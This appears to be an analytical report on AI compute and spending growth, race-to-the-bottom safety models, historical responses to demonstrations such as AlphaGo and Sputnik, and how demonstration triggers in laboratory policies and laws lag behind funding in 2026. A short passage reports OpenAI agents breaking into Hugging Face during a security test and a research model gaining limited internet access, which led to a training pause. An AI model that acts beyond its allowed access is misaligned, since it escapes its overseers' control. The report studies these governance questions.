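Epoch AI's autumn figures suggest that the world's computing power is growing more slowly than in the original example. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales measures compute sold each quarter, not all the compute in use. But if sales kept growing at that rate, the total would soon grow at the same rate, because recent sales would make up most of it. Epoch AI reported that the total grew 2.6-fold in a year.

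The leaders may have slowed too. In November Epoch estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The average, weighted by each company's compute at the end of 2025, is about 3.4-fold. If compute grows in line with spending, the doubling time is 2.6 years, close to the original answer.

Compute can grow faster or slower than spending. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year, so a laboratory that got the full benefit could quadruple its spending and get six times the compute. If it paid 30% more for each unit of compute, in line with the rise in rents in early 2026, it would get only about three times as much. A doubling time of two to four years is reasonable if recent trends continue, but a single large contract could shorten or lengthen it.

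### Two models of how spending responds

Some forecasts of AI progress include an assumption about how investors will react to better AI. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built one into *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI can do more kinds of work as "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the compute used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and it grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods.

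Spending rises moderately until the "wake-up", when AI can do a few per cent of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value. Investors then see how much money is at stake. The share of world output spent on AI chips and the share of chips used in the largest training run both rise faster until they reach fixed ceilings.

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. His central estimate was about three years. In that case, AI that can do all cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20%, so effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the rest would have to come from better algorithms or from the faster spending that follows the wake-up.

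Critics can object that the model leaves out obstacles such as a shortage of training data, and that nobody can observe the wake-up threshold. The threshold depends on what AI could do if companies used it fully, which is hard to measure and may be much more than what it does for them today.

Spending since 2023 fits the idea of a wake-up better than it fits the timing. The compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when AI companies' revenue was still tiny, so investors and cloud companies seem to have responded to what they expected AI to do later. Growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, even as AI became able to do far more work. The wake-up may have come early, with factory capacity limiting the response ever since. Or 2023 may have been only a small first reaction, and a larger one will follow if AI starts to replace many workers.

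*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, needs no wake-up. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary investment, AI chips and research. The planner knows in advance how much work AI will be able to automate, and starts investing before the benefits arrive. Adjustment costs keep the planner from buying everything at once, because compute gets more expensive when the world tries to expand it quickly. Economists often make such costs rise with the square of the expansion:

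total cost = I + (c/2) × I²/K

Here, I is the value of the new compute at normal prices, K is the value of the compute that already exists, and c sets how much rushing raises the cost. In a hypothetical case where K is $1 trillion and c is 1, adding $0.5 trillion of compute costs $0.625 trillion, 25% more than normal. Adding $2 trillion costs $4 trillion, twice the normal price. A patient investor would spread the larger purchase over several years.

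Even with adjustment costs, the best plan in GATE's standard version is to invest tens of trillions of dollars in AI almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that actual spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The most likely reason for the gap is that real investors don't know how much work AI will automate or when, and can't be sure that the profits will go to them rather than to customers or competitors. Real adjustment costs may also be higher than in the model, since a power station can't be built in a month, however much is spent on it.

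In Davidson's model, a demonstration could set off a wake-up if it persuaded investors that AI had passed the threshold. In GATE's standard version it would change nothing, because the planner already knows what is coming. The jump in 2023 therefore favours Davidson's model, but spending since then has been smooth enough to predict from past trends. In February 2026 Epoch forecast that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That quarter ended just before the Mythos preview, so it can't show whether Mythos affected spending, but it does show how little a new AI model can change spending within a quarter, when companies have already ordered most of the chips and started most of the buildings.

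Both models treat the world's compute as a single pool, so neither can represent a deal like the Colossus 1 lease. SpaceX's prices give a rough idea of one laboratory's adjustment costs. If Google's rate is a good guide, compute available within months cost at least three times as much per hour as compute under a long contract in 2025. Renting at that price lets a laboratory with enough money expand within weeks, but it doesn't increase the world's total compute.

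## What a funding surge does to the race between laboratories

More compute makes a laboratory faster, but how this affects safety depends partly on who else gets money. A demonstration can bring money to the laboratory that gave it, to its rivals, or to both. After ChatGPT, some of the new money went to OpenAI's rivals. DeepSeek took no outside money for over a year after R1.

It can be hard to say which laboratory is leading. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI, yet at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. New money for Anthropic widened its lead in valuation and helped it catch up in compute. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and argues that the only constraints on either are financial and physical. If that is right,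 a funding surge eases one of the only two kinds of constraint.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

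Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.4. Birch can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.4. If Birch let Alder win, its payoff would be only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so Birch chooses the lower safety level and wins.

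Alder therefore has to be less careful. At a safety level of 0.4 its score is 0.6, and Birch would have to go below 0.2 to win. That would give Birch a payoff of just under 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting Alder win. Birch therefore has no reason to undercut any further, and Alder wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

The general rule is that the winner's safety equals the gap between the two strongest teams, Δ, divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that the capabilities of n teams are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that talent and resources matter much more than cutting corners. The safety levels, which can never exceed 1, are:

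nobody knows any team's capability: s = µ / (e × n)

each team knows only its own: s = c / (e × n − e + 1)

everyone knows everyone's: s = Δ / e

In the first case, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference in value to the team between its own success and a rival's. But the team also makes disaster more likely by ε in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the formula.

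The table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know least about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is known to all, even a very strong team takes risks if a rival is close behind.

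### Where the money goes

The model doesn't mention investors, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* offers a way to include them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability as how fast a firm could develop AI given its "talent, money, and other resources". A funding surge then raises a team's capability. For Alder and Birch, with enmity still at 0.5, the results are:

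| What the surge does | Gap between the top two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 60% |
| Raises Alder, the leader, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Raises Birch by 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Raises Birch by 0.5, so that it overtakes | 0.3 | 40% |
| Raises both by 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Raises both by half | 0.3 | 40% |
| Creates a third laboratory with capability 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Creates a third laboratory with capability 0.95 | 0.05 | 90% |

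New money makes the race safer if it goes to the leader, but more dangerous if it goes to the follower, unless the follower gets enough to pull well ahead. A general boom has no effect if it adds the same amount to each laboratory, but it makes the race safer if it multiplies what they have, because that widens the gap between them.

A new laboratory affects the risk only if it becomes one of the two most capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but most of these programmes would not affect this calculation. Extra teams still increase the risk on average, because they narrow the expected gap between the top two. With n teams and a maximum capability of µ, that gap is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams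 can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

Unlike secret progress, a demonstration also gives rivals information. This adds risk if teams previously knew nothing about capabilities, including their own. If each team already knew its own capability, the information adds risk when enmity is high but can reduce it when enmity is low, as the first two rows of the earlier table show.

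The model assumes that teams choose once and never react to events. It also assumes that safety precautions slow a rich team as much as a poor one, so more money can't provide both safety and speed. Enmity is capped at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a shared disaster, although some governments may consider it worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers rivals who see coming second as infinitely bad, and concludes that they would rationally dismantle their safeguards.

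### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that can't win does no harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper about races between states, however, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a laggard can be more dangerous than a close competitor if it is hostile enough and not too far behind.

In the model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival waits too.

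A laboratory that is behind has only crude technology, which it can deploy only by working at the limit of what it understands. It takes that risk if enmity multiplied by the chance that the technology works is large enough. If such a laboratory catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better, so the race becomes safer. A laboratory with little chance of success waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

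Stafford and colleagues compare competing laboratories to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up and those level with the leader run fairly, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

This complicates the case for sending money to the leader. A surge may calm the race if it leaves a rival hopelessly behind, but a smaller one may leave the rival frustrated but still capable. The model can't show how large the surge would have to be, because knowledge in it grows at a fixed rate regardless of spending.

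*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing a simple game chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk, but the players had much less to lose than the directors of a laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

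### When firms choose how much to spend

Several models from 2026 let firms choose how much to invest or how fast to move. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. More money per firm always brings powerful AI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each expects to gain from building the AI, and extra money can make the AI safer because it pays for more precautions. Above a critical number of firms, extra money raises the risk. Firms then race even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

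According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A demonstration that attracts new entrants tends to do the opposite.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the incentive to hurry. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. The answer is:

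N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's future value that only the winner gets. Gan's figures give 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If a rule bound all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

Gan starts from a scenario in which racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four. These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set κ to match the assumed speed of the race,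 so comparing the figures is more useful than relying on any one of them.

In this model, a demonstration can speed up the race before any money arrives. If it convinces everyone that the winner will take 60% of the industry's value instead of 50%, a laboratory will accept each month of delay only if it reduces the danger by about 9.8%, up from 8.3%.

Spending more on safety helps less than one would expect. When Gan made every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories responded by raising capability spending from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Stafford and colleagues also found that making the most powerful version of a technology safer sometimes raised the overall risk, because states that had been holding back began to use it.

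*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that close races may not stay close, because a firm whose rivals are keeping pace does better to spend enough to jump ahead, or to drop back, than to match them. The leading developer's major releases come a median of one week after a rival's. If release dates are a fair guide to capability, the gap between the leading laboratories is tiny, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But laboratories can hold back a finished model until a rival releases one, so the true gap may be wider.

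Not every model predicts a rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may also delay a product so that a rival makes the first mistakes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when either firm's AI gets ahead of that research. In the simplest version, with a constant yearly risk of disaster, two level firms both gain by keeping pace with safety instead of racing if:

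yearly risk ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here α is how fast a firm's profits grow when it progresses at top speed, and β is how fast they shrink when its rival does. If safety research moves at half the top speed and α − β is 10% a year, the risk has to be at least 5% a year. The firms always race when the risk is below a certain level and hold back when it is above a second, higher level. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

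Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when teams know less about each other's progress. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model move only once. In a long race, a laboratory must see what its rival is doing to respond to it, so a demonstration might help both slow down.

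The models give different predictions of what rivals do when one laboratory slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it. Otherwise, they speed up.

### How governments responded to a rival's demonstration

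These theories assume that the racers know one another's position, or at least know how uncertain they are about it, but governments have often had to guess.

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. Two days after the match ended on 15 March, the South Korean government promised 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years. It did not make clear how much of this was new money. Officials were probably bringing forward existing plans, since they could hardly have drawn up a five-year programme in two days.

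China's response took longer. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. This was 16 months after the Seoul match, but less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. The plan's best-known figure, 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion), was a target for the size of the AI industry in 2030, not a promise of public money. China had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, so AlphaGo probably added urgency to a policy that officials already favoured.

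The American response to Sputnik involved more money. The Soviet Union put the satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, the US Defense Department set up the research agency ARPA with initial funding of about $520 million. The space agency NASA opened on 1 October 1958, almost a year after the launch. It could start that quickly because it took over an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a yearly budget of $100 million.

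Much larger sums came only after another demonstration. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and in May President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon. NASA's yearly spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, nine years after Sputnik.

Sputnik also misled people about who was ahead. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, and its rocket scientists were not far behind. But a Soviet missile had carried Sputnik into orbit, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had a large lead in nuclear missiles. By late 1961 reconnaissance satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the Americans had thought they were the laggard when they were the leader. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

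Investment came slowly in the case of nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere confirmed it within weeks. Albert Einstein's letter warning of a possible bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and a government committee then approved $6,000 for experiments. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, 44 months after the discovery.

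Physicists could repeat the Berlin experiment, but it didn't show that anyone could build a bomb small enough to use. In 1940 two refugee scientists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a small amount of a rare form of uranium might be enough. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the American effort grew quickly only after that. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. On 28 December Roosevelt approved a plan with about $500 million in listed costs, although the Army had started buying land before the reactor worked. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

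The Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but no German demonstration had prompted this fear, and Germany had given up on a large bomb project by 1942. That summer, as Stafford and colleagues recount, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculations behind this were wrong, but the physicists kept worrying about a catastrophe until they tested a bomb in July 1945. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but by then it had also spent most of the $2 billion.

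These cases are famous because governments responded, so they are weak evidence of how often a demonstration leads to public spending. They do suggest that governments act fastest when they already have a plan or an agency, and spend the most when they think they are behind.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if no one is racing. It can lead governments to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such talk would raise enmity. If the enmity between Alder and Birch rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the gap stays at 0.2, Alder's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 75%, although neither has gained any capability.

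Arms-race language was already widespread when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Killer Apps* (2019). The article called the arms-race story a mistaken view of the risks. It noted that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and that Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

People may talk about a race because there is one, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the language partly reflects real changes in strategy. The missile scare is better evidence for their view, because the Soviet lead didn't exist, yet fear of it helped justify a build-up.

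More recent pledges are harder to interpret. The European Union announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) lists the EU pledge, an $8 billion Chinese national AI fund and an $11 billion fund from a Chinese state bank as signs of an arms race. But governments also build data centres for their own industries, and the EU made its announcement at a summit scheduled long before R1's release.

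### Whether a rich leader can afford to be careful

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April 2026 fits the idea that ample funding lets a leading laboratory be cautious. The company had recently raised money, and it gave up sales by restricting access to the model. But it was also so short of compute that it would have struggled to serve the model to everyone anyway, and its restraint did not extend to the rest of its business. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight in June, both companies published calls for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to list their shares.

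The two aims conflicted on 4 June, Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, but warned that anyone who carried on during a pause could take the lead. The same day, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a conference that training models was extremely capital-intensive and that public markets were well suited to funding it.

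In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to back an international effort. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

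Altman said that listing OpenAI's shares that year would be "ill-advised", while Anthropic continued to prepare for a listing at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer and autumn, so a laboratory can pause briefly without an agreement.

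Investors seemed displeased with the September statements. Contracts tied to OpenAI's value fell 7% afterward on the trading platform Hyperliquid, and those tied to Anthropic fell 2.8%, according to Zhang (2026), also writing for Wallstreetcn. These are small weekend markets, and the delayed listing may have caused OpenAI's larger fall. Zhang quotes the CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa, who argued that both companies' valuations depend on moving fast, and that it is very hard to tell public shareholders "we need to slow down." Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges also unsettled some startups that relied on the two companies' models.

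Some observers suspected that the laboratories wanted a respectable reason to spend less on data centres. If so, financial pressure would be slowing the race, and a new surge of money would remove that pressure. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well, since its compute commitments were still rising in November.

The first year's payments under those commitments are slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. But the contracts only require Anthropic to pay for the computers, not to train more powerful models on them, so it could still be cautious and use the machines to serve customers instead.

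The type of funding also matters, because lenders and landlords expect payment on fixed dates, while shareholders can't ask for their money back. After its listing, Anthropic could probably stop training new models for a year and still pay for its compute. But a year without better models would give rivals time to take its customers, whose money it needs for the larger compute bills that follow.

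## Whether rules triggered by a demonstration can keep pace with the money

A demonstration trigger is a rule or promise that requires a set action once someone has shown a stated capability. A laboratory can make such a promise itself, or a government can write a similar requirement into law. To keep pace with the money, the action has to come before the laboratory has used its new funding to build a larger model.

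### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what to observe, who decides that it has happened, what must follow and how soon. Laws usually state only the last of these as a number of days, which makes them look faster than they are. The full delay is:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time allowed to act

In an invented example, a laboratory called Alder demonstrates a model on 1 March, signs a $20 billion round on 30 April and starts running its new chips 18 months after the demonstration. If a regulator needs 60 days to confirm the capability and then gives Alder 90 days to comply, the rule takes full effect on 29 July. That is three months after the signing but 13 months before the chips start. If Alder instead rents machines that are already running, it could be using them by June, before the rule takes full effect.

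Capability triggers depend on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They track the danger most directly, but someone has to run the tests, and experts may disagree about the results. Compute triggers depend on how many calculations went into training, which a laboratory can count and even predict, though the number doesn't show what the model can do. Incident triggers, such as the theft of a model, leave less to argue about, but the harm may already have happened. Money triggers depend on the size of a transaction, such as a share purchase. An official can apply one without understanding the model, but most large funding rounds have nothing to do with a dangerous capability.

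### What the laboratories promised

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described capability triggers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names in advance a dangerous capability and the protections it would require, and delays deployment if a model has the capability before the protections are ready. Karnofsky (2024) then studied which capabilities could serve as triggers. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and nobody has to slow down before then.

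An if-then commitment does not need a deadline set in days, because it requires protections to be ready before deployment. But it applies to the model that has the capability, while new funding mostly pays for the next model. A laboratory could keep the commitment and still sign compute contracts every week while working on the protections.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, promised to pause development if the company's models outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches. The commentary notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. In the month Anthropic dropped it, the company raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. A pause would by then have cost far more, though this doesn't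 show that investors asked for the change. The policy now relies more on published risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have outsiders review. Anthropic also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had a similar exception. The company could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

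OpenAI's best-known promise, made in its 2018 charter, was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was, and to work out the terms case by case, with no deadline for any of this.

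Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise to help a rival. That month, investors offered to invest in Anthropic, one of the rivals the promise might have covered, at a valuation of $800 billion. A laboratory risks little by making such a promise while every rival is far behind, and it has the strongest reason to abandon the promise when it would apply.

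### What the law requires, and when

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or after the developer learns that it will. Laboratories plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before anyone has seen the model. But many models have passed that threshold since 2023, so the notice doesn't indicate whether a particular model will astonish people.

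The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, a first report is due two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious security breach and ten days after a death.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Anthropic announced its $65 billion May funding round seven weeks after the Mythos preview, so a laboratory could demonstrate a model and raise that much between two summaries.

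Neither law requires a laboratory to pause after sending a notice. An official notified within two weeks learns of the model about as quickly as investors made offers after Mythos, but still has to decide how to respond.

The US merger review law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, requires companies to report share purchases above a threshold (about $134 million in 2026) and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. If officials ask for more documents, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply them.

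The Act covers little of the money that goes to AI laboratories. Investors can buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without reporting it if they intend to stay passive. In May, Anthropic raised $50 billion of new money by selling about 5% of its shares, so a passive fund with no earlier stake could have bought them all without a filing. Non-voting shares don't count, and convertible notes count only once the holder converts them into voting shares. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". These generally become voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unconnected buyer.

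Cloud contracts usually fall outside the Act because the customer buys a service rather than a company. Competition authorities can still investigate a partnership, as the FTC did, but the deal goes ahead in the meantime. In 2024 Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and concluded that neither qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

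The longest wait was for shares sold to the public. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft listing documents confidentially on 1 June and filed them publicly on 26 October, when it noted that nobody could buy the shares until the registration took effect. It priced the shares on 18 November, 170 days after the confidential draft. Regulators used this time to check what the company told investors, not whether its models were safe, and some of the delay may have been Anthropic's choice.

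| Rule or promise | Type | Who decides that it applies | What must follow | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | Capability | Usually the laboratory | Protections | Before deployment |
| OpenAI's charter | A rival's capability | OpenAI | Stop competing and assist | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | Compute | The developer, with the Commission able to check | Notice | 2 weeks |
| EU code of practice | Incident | The developer | First report | 2 to 15 days |
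| California's SB 53 | Incident | The developer | Report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| US merger review | Money | The companies, under fixed rules | A wait before completion | 30 days or more |
| US share registration | Money | The company, by choosing to list | A wait before the sale | 170 days for Anthropic |

Anthropic received offers within two weeks of the Mythos preview and leased Colossus 1 after about a month, with the machines due within another month. A rule that only requires a report can work as quickly as the offers arrived. A 30-day wait would have delayed the lease if the law had covered it. Officials who first had to establish what Mythos could do would probably have been too late for both the offers and the lease, but they would still have been in time for the data centres Anthropic ordered in April, most of which won't open until 2027 or later.

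### Mythos and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos from the start because of its own tests, so there was no delay between the demonstration and the precaution. The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company announced the public release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

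Restricting Mythos gave some companies time to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, but it did not delay Anthropic's funding. By the time the public could use a Mythos-class model, Anthropic had closed its $65 billion round and leased a data centre.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were shorter. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

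The September pause is the clearest case of an incident trigger at a frontier laboratory. OpenAI noticed a specific failure, stopped the work and changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Someone must still give that order, however, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The pause lasted eleven days, which is too short to affect a compute contract that runs for years.

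### Anthropic's threshold and its share sale

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it can be met in two ways. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. The second way also requires that AI's own contribution, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly explains a substantial part of the speed-up, and that further acceleration seems likely.

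Anthropic revised this threshold in 2026, as its August *Risk Report* shows. A laboratory that writes its own triggers can also change them, though an early definition may have faults that need correcting.

The company reached the threshold in the middle of selling its shares:

| Date in 2026 | Safety threshold | Share sale |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards | Public filing |
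| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | First amendment |
| 5 November | METR publishes its outside review | |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold | Second amendment |
| 17 November | | 825 million shares proposed at $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | | 980 million shares sold at $83 |
| 20 November | | Sale closes |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day waiting period for new models | |

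Anthropic had the proceeds ten days after it declared the threshold met, and announced the waiting period ten days after that. Securities law determined when Anthropic disclosed the declaration, because a company selling shares risks a lawsuit if it leaves out something important. No AI law put comparable pressure on Anthropic. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors who read the amended prospectus learned of the declaration before most of the public.

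The threshold may also have been met months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported publicly that leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

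If METR's less favoured possibility is right, noticing and deciding took 118 days, from 15 July to 10 November, and the rest of the response took 20 days. A factor of 1.97 is practically 2, so the exact date depends partly on how one draws the trend line. Any trigger that requires a definite answer about a gradual change has this weakness.

The second amendment based Anthropic's declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Counting expectations makes the trigger faster, because progress can be measured only after the research behind it is finished. But it also makes the result hard to check. Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

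METR's access had other limits. It saw Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese technology site DoNews. It also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but couldn't finish because Anthropic changed the scope midway.

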